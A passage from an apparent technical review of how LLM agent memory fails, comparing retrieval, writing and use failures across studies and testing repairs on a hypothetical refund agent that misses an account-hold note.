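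This arithmetic is valid only if the supplied record is a fair substitute for normal retrieval. Goyal and Ray excluded one memory format, a graph of linked facts, because the models did worse when given isolated facts than when they searched the graph normally.

### Missed here, found in another context

A retrieval-context shift is present only if the search misses a record in one context and finds it in another, using the same store. A large retrieval loss in context A isn't enough to show this, because the search might miss note 2 in every context. In context B, the search returns note 2 without help, so the retrieval loss there is zero, and the two results together indicate a shift.

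The two contexts must involve the same decision. Almost any record will come up if the query quotes it, so a search for "hold on account 88" shows only that note 2 exists and that the index works. If the search misses the note for every realistic version of the refund request, the context isn't the cause, and the note resembles the memories that Behnam and Wang's retriever never returned.

Both searches must also use the store as it was at the time of the payment. Even a clear difference in retrieval doesn't show that the missing note caused the payment, so the evaluator still needs the crossed test.

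*MedCache* also illustrates how a filter can produce this pattern. It compares ways of dividing a patient's history among specialist agents. When each specialist could read only its own part, the system found less of the relevant evidence because some of it was in another specialist's memory. The retrieval context includes which specialist is active, so one agent can miss a record that another would find.

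### Where memory agents mostly fail

Studies that sort failures by stage reach conflicting conclusions. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, from March 2026, blames retrieval. The researchers took ten long conversations from LoCoMo and stored them in three ways: as raw excerpts, as extracted facts and as session summaries. They searched each store by embeddings, by keywords (BM25) and by a combined method in which a language model picked the best five results from the other two. These are the percentages of 1,540 questions that the system answered correctly:

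| Stored as | Embeddings | BM25 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw excerpts | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

Average scores differ by about 20 points across the three search methods, but by only about 6 across the three ways of writing records (66.3% to 72.7%). The researchers put the effect of writing at 3–8 points for any given search method, but their own results for BM25, a keyword search, span 13.3 points because extracted facts did especially badly with it. Search method still mattered more overall, though its effect depended on how the system had written the records.

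Across the nine combinations, retrieval failures affected 11–46% of all questions and failures to use a relevant memory affected 4–8%. But the retrieval figure includes cases where the store lacked the necessary detail. Those failures happened at the writing stage, and the published categories don't show how many there were.

#### Store size

*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) reports a very different result. An agent with limited memory read ten short facts, kept the last five and then answered two questions. In 53% of cases, it had discarded the fact it needed before the question arrived. All 319 of its failures involved discarded records.

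The search was easy because each question named the fact it was about and no other fact matched. When the agent kept all ten facts, the same search never failed. Huang repeated the test with sentences and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. With all ten sentences in the store, searching by shared words missed 8.3% of the needed sentences and searching by embeddings missed 2.3%. The finding that every failure came from discarding therefore depends on a tiny store and unusually clear questions.

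More generally, no search can return a record that the store has discarded. The LoCoMo experiment couldn't reveal this problem when it tested raw excerpts, because they all stayed in the store.

When an agent discards a note, the failure can easily look like a shift in context. Huang's agent found every fact followed by at most two others, 58.5% of those followed by three to five, and none followed by six or more. If a customer kept talking and the refund agent then forgot the hold, the added conversation would seem to have made the search miss the note. Rerunning context B's search on the store as it was at that moment would show which had happened, because a discarded note would be missing from those results too.

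#### Failures with perfect retrieval

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions from LongMemEval with all the necessary evidence in the prompt, so no retrieval was needed. The model got 36 wrong, and judge models from two families attributed 16 of these to "state drift", in which the relevant facts are in the prompt but the model relies on an outdated or incomplete version of them. These errors are much like the obsolete-fact errors that Poikarayil and colleagues produced by swapping statements.

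Those 16 cases are 44% of the failures but 5% of the questions, which is close to the 4–8% of questions with failures of use in the LoCoMo experiment. The two results are therefore more compatible than they look. When an experiment rules out retrieval failures, other errors make up a larger share of the failures, even if they are no more common. The 44% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 30–60%, and human annotators tended to label fewer failures as drift than the judges did.

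The same arithmetic helps explain a result from January 2026. Shen and colleagues sorted the errors of several memory systems on their tool-call tasks. In the weaker systems, most errors occurred because the search missed the evidence. Missed evidence was still the largest category in the stronger systems, but they had a larger share of errors after retrieval, when the evidence was in the prompt and the model didn't use it.

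With raw excerpts in the LoCoMo experiment, replacing BM25 with the combined search cut retrieval failures from 35.3% to 11.4% of questions, while failures of use rose only from 5.1% to 6.2%. As a share of all failures, however, failures of use rose from about 13% to 33%, mostly because retrieval failures fell. This larger share doesn't mean that stronger systems are worse at using what they retrieve. Evaluators should therefore report each kind of failure as a percentage of all cases as well as of all failures.

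#### Query, task and system

Real differences remain after this correction. LoCoMo's questions are directly about something in the conversations, while Shen and colleagues' incomplete requests contain less for the search to match. Their tasks also require more of the model, which made the most mistakes on settings the user had never specified, often inventing a plausible value instead of using the tool's default.

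Questions that combine information from several conversations seem particularly prone to state drift. In Fan and colleagues' test, state drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on such questions, compared with 2 of 8 on questions about a fact that had changed. In their analysis of MemoryArena, a benchmark of agent tasks, it caused 63.5% of the failures in shopping tasks but 19.0% in travel planning, where misunderstanding the information was the main problem.

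*MemFail* shows that the same four memory systems can fail in different ways depending on the task. In one task, a user mentions liking fedoras, beanies and bucket hats in separate conversations and later asks which hats to pack for mixed weather. Most of the systems failed at retrieval because the search didn't return all the preferences. When the task depended on a rule with a condition, as in Thorne's case, the systems tended to lose the condition while summarising. When given long descriptions of people, Mem0 never stored many of the details.

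Xiang and colleagues found that most errors on older benchmarks came from missing evidence, but on their own benchmark, 61–62% of errors in Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Their benchmark tests whether a model can judge if it should rely on a memory, so retrieving the memory isn't enough. Systems also differed on the same task. When a memory contradicted verified evidence, 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval, while 95.7% of LightMem's came from failing to retrieve the memory.

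The clearest evidence that the system's design matters comes from Goyal and Ray, because they kept the questions and the models the same. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and stored them either as excerpts or as notes written by a model:

| Stored as | Total loss | Retrieval | Writing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 45.0 points | 36.4 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Notes | 58.4 points | 3.6 | 46.7 | 8.1 |

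Retrieval caused about 80% of the loss with excerpts, while writing caused about 80% of it with notes. Retrieval probably caused so little of the loss with notes because it had few notes to leave out. The notes were limited to 128 KiB (roughly 130,000 characters), and the model received about 111 KiB of them. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a model that wrote better notes might have lost less.

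So no single stage causes most memory-agent failures. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang and colleagues replaced each stage's output with a correct one and traced 394 of 467 failures to a source. Retrieval accounted for 34%, writing for 18%, updating for 10% and answering for the remaining 38%. These figures describe one assistant with a 4-billion-parameter model and a memory of images and text. To find out where the refund agent fails, a developer has to run the same substitutions on it.

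### The closest evidence of a shift

None of these failure counts measures how often a retrieval-context shift occurs. The experiments tested each question in only one context, so the counts do not separate records that the search would miss in any context from records that it would find in another.

*Know It, Act on It* comes closest, because it tests each memory twice. One test asks for the fact directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other sets a task in which the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Mem0 passed the direct test but failed the task in 722 cases. The researchers reran these tasks with the original conversation excerpt in the prompt, and then with the preference stated outright:

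| How the user had originally revealed the preference | Cases | Excerpt was enough | Needed the plain statement | Still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied it | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

The researchers count a case as a retrieval failure only if the excerpt was enough, which gives 30.7%, but this may be too low. Mem0 stores short facts extracted from conversations, and its correct answers to the direct questions suggest that it usually had the preference in a usable form. The stored fact was probably more like the plain statement than the excerpt, so retrieving it might have been enough in many of the cases that needed the plain statement. The list of records that Mem0 returned for each task would show whether it had missed the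 stored preference.

These cases look like a shift, but they aren't context pairs, and neither are Li and colleagues' direct and indirect questions. To isolate the shift, the researchers would have to keep the picnic request the same and change only the surrounding conversation.

### When the whole task domain shifts

Researchers also use "shift" for a much larger change, in which an agent moves to a different kind of work. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* studied agents that switched from coding to mathematics. Over 60 runs of 979 tasks each, it compared agents that could adjust, as they worked, how they retrieved, wrote or managed memories, or all three, with agents that had fixed settings or no memory.

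On the coding tasks, memory raised accuracy from 39% to 54–61%, and adjusting how the agent managed its store helped most. After the switch, recovery depended mainly on how good the underlying model already was at mathematics. All conditions, including the one without memory, soon reached similar results.

This experiment measures something different from a test of retrieval-context shift. The tasks and their right answers change, and the agent keeps writing new records, so a drop in performance can have several causes. For example, the store may contain nothing useful about the new work. If the company moved the refund agent to customs claims, it would probably make many errors because it had never stored the relevant facts.

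An agent's usual accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well it recovers from such a change. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) ranked memory-management methods by long-run accuracy and by how well they recovered after a shift. For a group of keyword-based methods on LoCoMo, the two rankings were negatively correlated after an interruption (−0.30), so the more accurate methods tended to recover less well. On a second benchmark, HaluMem-Long, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

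Smaller shifts in retrieval context can still occur while the domain is changing. The evaluator can look for them by taking a snapshot of the store at one point in the transition and running context pairs on it.

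## Choosing a repair and testing it again

Once the substitutions have shown which step failed, the developer can pick a repair that acts on that step. In context A, the crossed test attributed 78 of the refund agent's 80 points to retrieval, so adding a warning about hasty payments to the prompt would address the wrong step. Each repair should improve one test result and may worsen another:

| Repair | Step it acts on | What should improve | What could get worse |
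|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the task alone | Forming the query | The needed record turns up in both contexts | Cases where a recent message says what to look for |
| Search with several rewordings | Forming the query | The needed record drops out less often | Recall, if the queries share a fixed number of places |
| Rerank the results | Ranking | Near misses move up | Response time |
| Filter by scope | Choosing candidates | Fewer records from other accounts compete | Records with a wrong label disappear |
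| Always load binding rules | Bypasses the search | The agent sees the rule in every context | The agent follows rules that don't apply |
| Retrieve more records | The cut-off | Near misses reach the prompt | So do outdated and irrelevant records |
| Check whether a record applies | Use | Fewer harmful uses | The agent ignores useful records |
| Confirm before a costly action | The action | Fewer irreversible errors | Delays and refusals |

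A retrieval repair should shrink the retrieval-mediated effect and leave the direct effect roughly unchanged. If wrong payments fall but note 2 is still missing from the prompt, the agent has probably just become more cautious.

### Changing the query

If the refund agent searches with only the task description, talk of a late parcel can't push the hold out of the results. *SemaClaw* (2026) recommends running a search like this first, so that the agent sees existing constraints before it starts work.

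The drawback is that a search often needs recent messages to capture what the user means. For example, "do the same for the other account" is useless as a search query without them. In *M2A* (2026), giving the component that manages memory about five turns of recent conversation substantially improved performance. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by searching once with the conversation and once without, and reserving space in the prompt for results from each.

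Searching with several rewordings has mixed results. In *MemUse* (2026), a model turned each user message into one to three search queries. In some conditions, these queries found fewer of the needed passages than the original message, partly because they had to share ten result slots. In two conditions, replies made better use of memory, by 7 to 8 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports a clear improvement when the agent analyses the question before searching, though retrieval takes longer.

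A retriever can have better average results and still be more sensitive to how queries are worded. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) merged the rankings of two document retrievers. When the queries became more technical, the merged ranking lost 13.6% of its nDCG@10, while the embedding retriever alone lost 9.9%. The merged ranking still scored slightly higher (0.715 against 0.703).

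### Scoring records by usefulness

Reranking, which helped in the LoCoMo experiment, reorders a shortlist from an ordinary search. It could move note 2 up from third place, but it couldn't recover the nut allergy in the macaron example, because the allergy would rarely be on the shortlist.

*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores every stored record instead of a shortlist. The system gives each record, with the user's request, to a model called Jev, which outputs a probability rather than text. This is Jev's estimate of how likely the record is to contain information needed for a good answer. The system ranks the records by this probability and puts the top five in the prompt.

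They tested it on the 125 indirect questions from *Keep It InMind*. For each question, every method ranked the same 241 exchanges between user and assistant, one of which contained the needed fact:

| Method | Needed exchange ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Jetriever | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| BM25, user's words only | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| MiniLM embeddings, user's words only | 0.0% | 2.4% |

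In one case, the user asked about cold medicine after mentioning high blood pressure in an earlier exchange. High blood pressure rules out common decongestants. Jetriever ranked the earlier exchange 1st, MiniLM ranked it 54th and BM25 ranked it 178th. With Jetriever's top five results in the prompt, GPT-5-mini handled 76.0% of the questions properly, compared with at most 16.0% with earlier retrieval methods. It handled 84.0% properly when it received the relevant fact directly.

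The gap is far too large to be chance, but the test favors the method because the instruction to Jev explicitly asked for indirectly relevant personal information, which these questions require. In addition, MiniLM is a small embedding model, and the larger one appears only in the earlier study's results.

The cause of the gain is less certain. On 20 of the questions, Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model asked to judge usefulness. Both placed the needed exchange in the top 50 for 18 questions, but Jev ranked it first for 17 and Qwen for 8. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, meaning that Jev's training made its probabilities match how often it is right. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison on 20 questions can't establish that calibration was the cause.

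A broader test used 60 questions from MemoryAgentBench, which covers four memory skills. Jetriever averaged 55.4% and ReFind, an agent that searches raw chat logs, averaged 44.3%. Jetriever did better on 13 questions, worse on 3 and equally well on 44. An exact test on the 16 questions where they differed gives *p* ≈ 0.02, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each average weights the four skills equally, although one skill had only three questions.

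Scoring 241 exchanges cost about $0.008 per request. An agent that searched at each of 50 steps would spend about $0.42 per task on retrieval, and the cost grows in proportion to the size of the store. More importantly, the researchers ran no context pairs. Jev's scores still depend on the text of the request, so a long complaint about a parcel could lower the score of the hold. This seems less likely than with embeddings, but someone would have to test it.

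### Filters and rules that bypass the search

A scope filter limits which records an agent can retrieve. *ShardMemo* (2026) applies the filter before ranking, so a ranking mistake can miss a permitted record but can't return a forbidden one. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a memory system that left out a filter on a shared search path, which could let one agent's memories appear in another's context.

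Some rules should reach the prompt whatever the search returns. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) points out that a formatting rule such as "put USD next to amounts" has nothing in common with a question about a particular company, so a similarity search will miss it. The paper's system loads unconditional rules before the agent starts and searches for the others again between tool calls, when new data may make them relevant. On 71 scenarios, agents using this system complied with past corrections 95% of the time, compared with 55% for agents given retrieved excerpts of old conversations. The system also rewrote corrections as short commands and resolved conflicts between users, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from always loading rules.

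Showing an agent its whole memory bank at every step can work less well than reminding it selectively. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a separate memory agent that chose when to remind the main agent of something. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the average score was higher with these reminders than with the whole memory bank shown at every step.

A rule in the prompt can still go unused, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, found with rules that a user had mentioned only in passing. In one scenario, the user remarks that every public endpoint (an address through which outside programs reach the software) needs a rate limit, and later asks for a new endpoint for password resets. The search returned the passage with the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the model often ignored it. An extra step then pulled standing rules out of the retrieved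 notes and listed them at the top of the prompt:

| What the model saw | Followed the rule | Followed it on the hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes, unchanged | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| With a general summary added | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| With standing rules at the top | 94.7% | 78.9% |

The general summary is a good control because it uses the same extra model call as the repair. On the original scenarios the summary didn't help, so the repair's gain came from picking out the rules. On the hardest version, most of the gain could have come from the extra call. With about 20 scenarios per column, one scenario changes the rate by roughly 5 points. The repair only affects how the model uses retrieved text, so it would not help in context A, where the hold never reaches the prompt.

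None of these experiments ran the same task in two contexts, so they don't show whether scope filters or always-loaded rules make an agent less sensitive to context. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) planned runs with a coding agent whose retriever ignored scope, which would at least have measured the filter's effect, but the researchers never ran them.

### Telling the agent what the store contains

Showing the agent an index of the records is an alternative to loading them, and it takes less compute. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested whether a model can tell from such an index, before retrieving anything, that the store contains a record it must not rely on. In the paper's example, the user planned a Saturday hike and later cancelled it. An agent that finds the plan but not the cancellation will answer as if the hike were still on.

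The index contained counts of active, replaced, retracted and expired records, and attribute names such as "hiking_preference" without their values. The researchers tested each of 148 questions on three versions of a store: one where the relevant record was valid, one where it was no longer valid, and one where it was missing. The question was identical each time, so its wording couldn't reveal which version was being used. They used AUC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well a reader's ratings identified the cases with an invalid record.

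When the index named every replaced, retracted or expired attribute, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.91, and a simple lookup that compared the question's embedding with the listed names scored 0.88. Models were more useful on long lists. When the researchers padded the list of replaced attributes to 60 names, the lookup's score on those cases fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and two GPT-5.6 models beat it by 0.13 to 0.14.

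The quality of the index mattered more than the choice of reader. On a larger set of questions, replacing the reference labels in the index with labels from FR-Bank, a real memory system, lowered the lookup's score from 0.75 to 0.59 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.82 to 0.71. FR-Bank had marked 5,968 entries as out of date, compared with about 102 in the reference labels.

An index can also guide retrieval. An ordinary top-five search returned 54 of 104 records that should have stopped the agent. Also fetching invalid records whose names matched the question raised the total to 85, while the average number of records per question rose only from 5.00 to 5.46. The total was also 85 when a model decided when to fetch. Mullick and Tüzün didn't score answers or actions, so the effect on the agent's behaviour is unknown.

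Note 2 is a valid record, so the refund case differs from theirs until the review closes. But the same idea would work. If every prompt included the line "Holds exist for: account 88", the agent would know to fetch the hold, whatever the customer had been talking about.

### Deciding whether to use a record

If the wrong record reaches the prompt, the agent needs a way to reject it. *PATH-Bench* (2026) has a model choose whether to keep, ignore or summarise each retrieved memory, and *MemHarness* rewrites or rejects retrieved memories. *COUNTERMEM* stores each correction with the condition under which it applies, and trains a selector to pick one of up to three retrieved records or none.

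For example, an agent is asked for people aged at least 18 but writes a database query for ages above 18. The system runs the corrected query on the same database, confirms that it works, and saves the correction with a note that it applies only to requests that include the boundary age. If a later request is for people strictly above 18, the correction would introduce an error, so the agent should skip it.

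When the selector chose a record for a look-alike request of this kind, using it made things worse in 11.8% of cases with the stored conditions and 34.2% without them. The conditions made less difference on ordinary tasks (4.2% with them, 6.1% without). The look-alike test favours the method somewhat, because the researchers kept a request only after confirming that the stored condition was false for it. A correction may fail on real requests for reasons its condition doesn't cover.

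In another experiment, agents received valid records meant for other decisions. About 80% of the actions these records changed got worse, compared with about 10% for matched records. Matched records changed actions more often, so a good selector doesn't simply make the agent use memory less. But none of the experiments compared the trained selector with a fixed rule, so the benefit may come mostly from the conditions and the matching.

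*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps two lists for each memory, one of situations in which to use it and one of situations in which to avoid it. When a memory seems to have done harm, the system replays the task once with only that memory and once with no memories. If the memory did harm where it didn't apply, the system can add a situation to the avoid list and leave the memory's text unchanged. If it did harm where it should have applied, a model looks for a fault in the text.

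By this reasoning, note 1 can stay as written, with the warning "avoid if the account is on hold" added. The warning would help only if it made the agent check for a hold, because the agent must be able to tell whether a condition is met before it acts, and nothing in the prompt in context A mentions a hold.

### Checking before a costly action

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the action as well as the memory. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored 60 days ago, which is good enough for sending routine documents but not for sending a valuable item.

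Let *p* be the chance that the account has a hold the agent hasn't seen, *L* the loss from a wrong payment, *d* the cost of not paying now, and *v* the cost of a perfectly reliable check. The expected costs are

pay at once: *pL*

check first: *v* + *pd*

refuse: *d*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *d* is $10, *v* is $1 and a wrong payment loses the whole refund. For a $120 refund, paying at once costs $6.00 on average, checking costs $1.50 and refusing costs $10.00, so the agent should check. For a $12 refund, paying at once costs $0.60 on average, so the agent should pay without checking.

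Wang and colleagues extend this reasoning to unreliable checks and to actions that depend on several memories. They tested the resulting gate on 640 cases, many with memories that had become wrong. By their main measure, the rate of harmful actions was 66.7% when the agent always went ahead, 23.7% when it ran every available check and 0% with the gate. The gate allowed only 44% of actions, including all the safe ones. It also required about 38% less checking than running every available check.

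The check has to use something other than the retrieved notes. Asking the refund agent "are you sure?" in context A would only make the model reread a prompt that doesn't mention the hold. Querying the fraud team's system or searching only for holds on account 88 would catch the error.

Letting the model choose what to check is also risky. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents that could check one of three stored constraints picked the one that mattered in 0.3% of runs. A rule in the prompt raised this to 43.7%, not far above the 33% expected from random choice. Only a rule that supplied complete information brought it close to 100%. For refunds, ordinary software can look for holds before every large payment.

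### Three repairs for the refund agent

**Raising *k* from 2 to 3** brings in note 2, which ranked third in context A. The agent then reads notes 1, 3 and 2. The crossed test didn't include that prompt, so the agent's payment rate with it needs measuring. In a store with hundreds of notes, a note about a hold on account 38 might rank third instead. *Memanto* (2026) reported better question answering after raising the number of retrieved records from 10 to 40 and then to 100, but larger limits made Poikarayil and colleagues' models less accurate.

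**Filtering by account** does the same job without lengthening the prompt. The program reads the account number from the refund request and reserves one of the two places for notes labelled with that account. Note 2 takes that place and note 1 takes the other. If the program lists note 2 first, the model gets exactly the prompt that led to payment in 12% of runs in the crossed test, down from 90%.

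If the filter returned only notes about account 88, it would drop note 1, and the agent would have no instruction to pay on accounts without a hold. If it excluded only notes about other accounts, it would change nothing, because notes 1 and 3 are general and would still outrank the hold.

**Always loading holds** works only if the system labels them as holds when it writes them. If the system filed the fraud team's message, "please wait on 88 until we're done", as a general remark, the message would never load. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) similarly has a model decide, as it writes each entry, whether the entry is for everyone, one user, one agent or one user with one agent. A mistake in that decision affects every later search. Someone also has to remove the label when the review closes, and a company with hundreds of open holds would need to filter them by account anyway.

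The account filter is the best choice here because refund requests already include an account number and the crossed test has measured the filter's likely effect.

### The retest

The retest needs new context pairs, because the developer has designed the repair around the old ones. Some should involve other rules and accounts, since a filter built for account 88 might fail when a customer gives an order number instead. The steps are:

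1. Write new same-action and changed-action pairs and fix the right actions before running the repaired agent.
2. Run only the search, with the old and new versions, on the same read-only snapshot.
3. Run both agents several times on every pair, in random order.
4. Repeat the four controls and the crossed test.
5. Compare the two agents separately on each kind of pair.

Step 2 takes little work, and if the needed record is still missing, the retest can stop there. Identical results in both contexts don't prove the repair worked, because a search that always misses note 2 also produces them.

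A repair that always loads holds complicates this step because it adds labels to the store, so the two agents no longer have the same *M*. The evaluator can split the test into two parts. The first is to add correct labels by hand to a copy of the store and check whether the repair works with them. The second is to run the original messages through the memory-writing process again and measure how often the labels it writes are correct.

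The old agent has to run again too, since cases chosen for having failed tend to do better on a second run even without a repair. An agent without memory is another useful comparison. In one of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's scenarios, the agent did everything right without memory but scored zero with three of their earlier memory systems. With their final system, the agent still passed every scenario it had passed without memory, though there were only about seven of these.

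Hao and colleagues accept an edited memory only if it does at least as well as both the old memory and no memory, within a small tolerance, on every task they test. These tasks include the one that exposed the problem, earlier tasks where the memory had helped, and other related tasks. An evaluator who adopts this rule should compare averages over several runs, since one unlucky run could lead them to reject a good repair.

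The changed-action pairs show whether the agent still changes its action when it should. Suppose a developer always loads holds and gets these invented results on 100 new pairs of each kind:

| Right in both contexts | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same-action pairs | 74 | 93 |
| Changed-action pairs | 81 | 60 |

The repaired agent now holds refunds on accounts whose reviews have closed, because the old holds still load and the notes closing those reviews often don't. The first row alone would hide this error and make the repair look successful. The developer could fix the error by loading each hold together with the latest note on its review. The evaluator would then need another set of new pairs, because the developer has seen the results on these.
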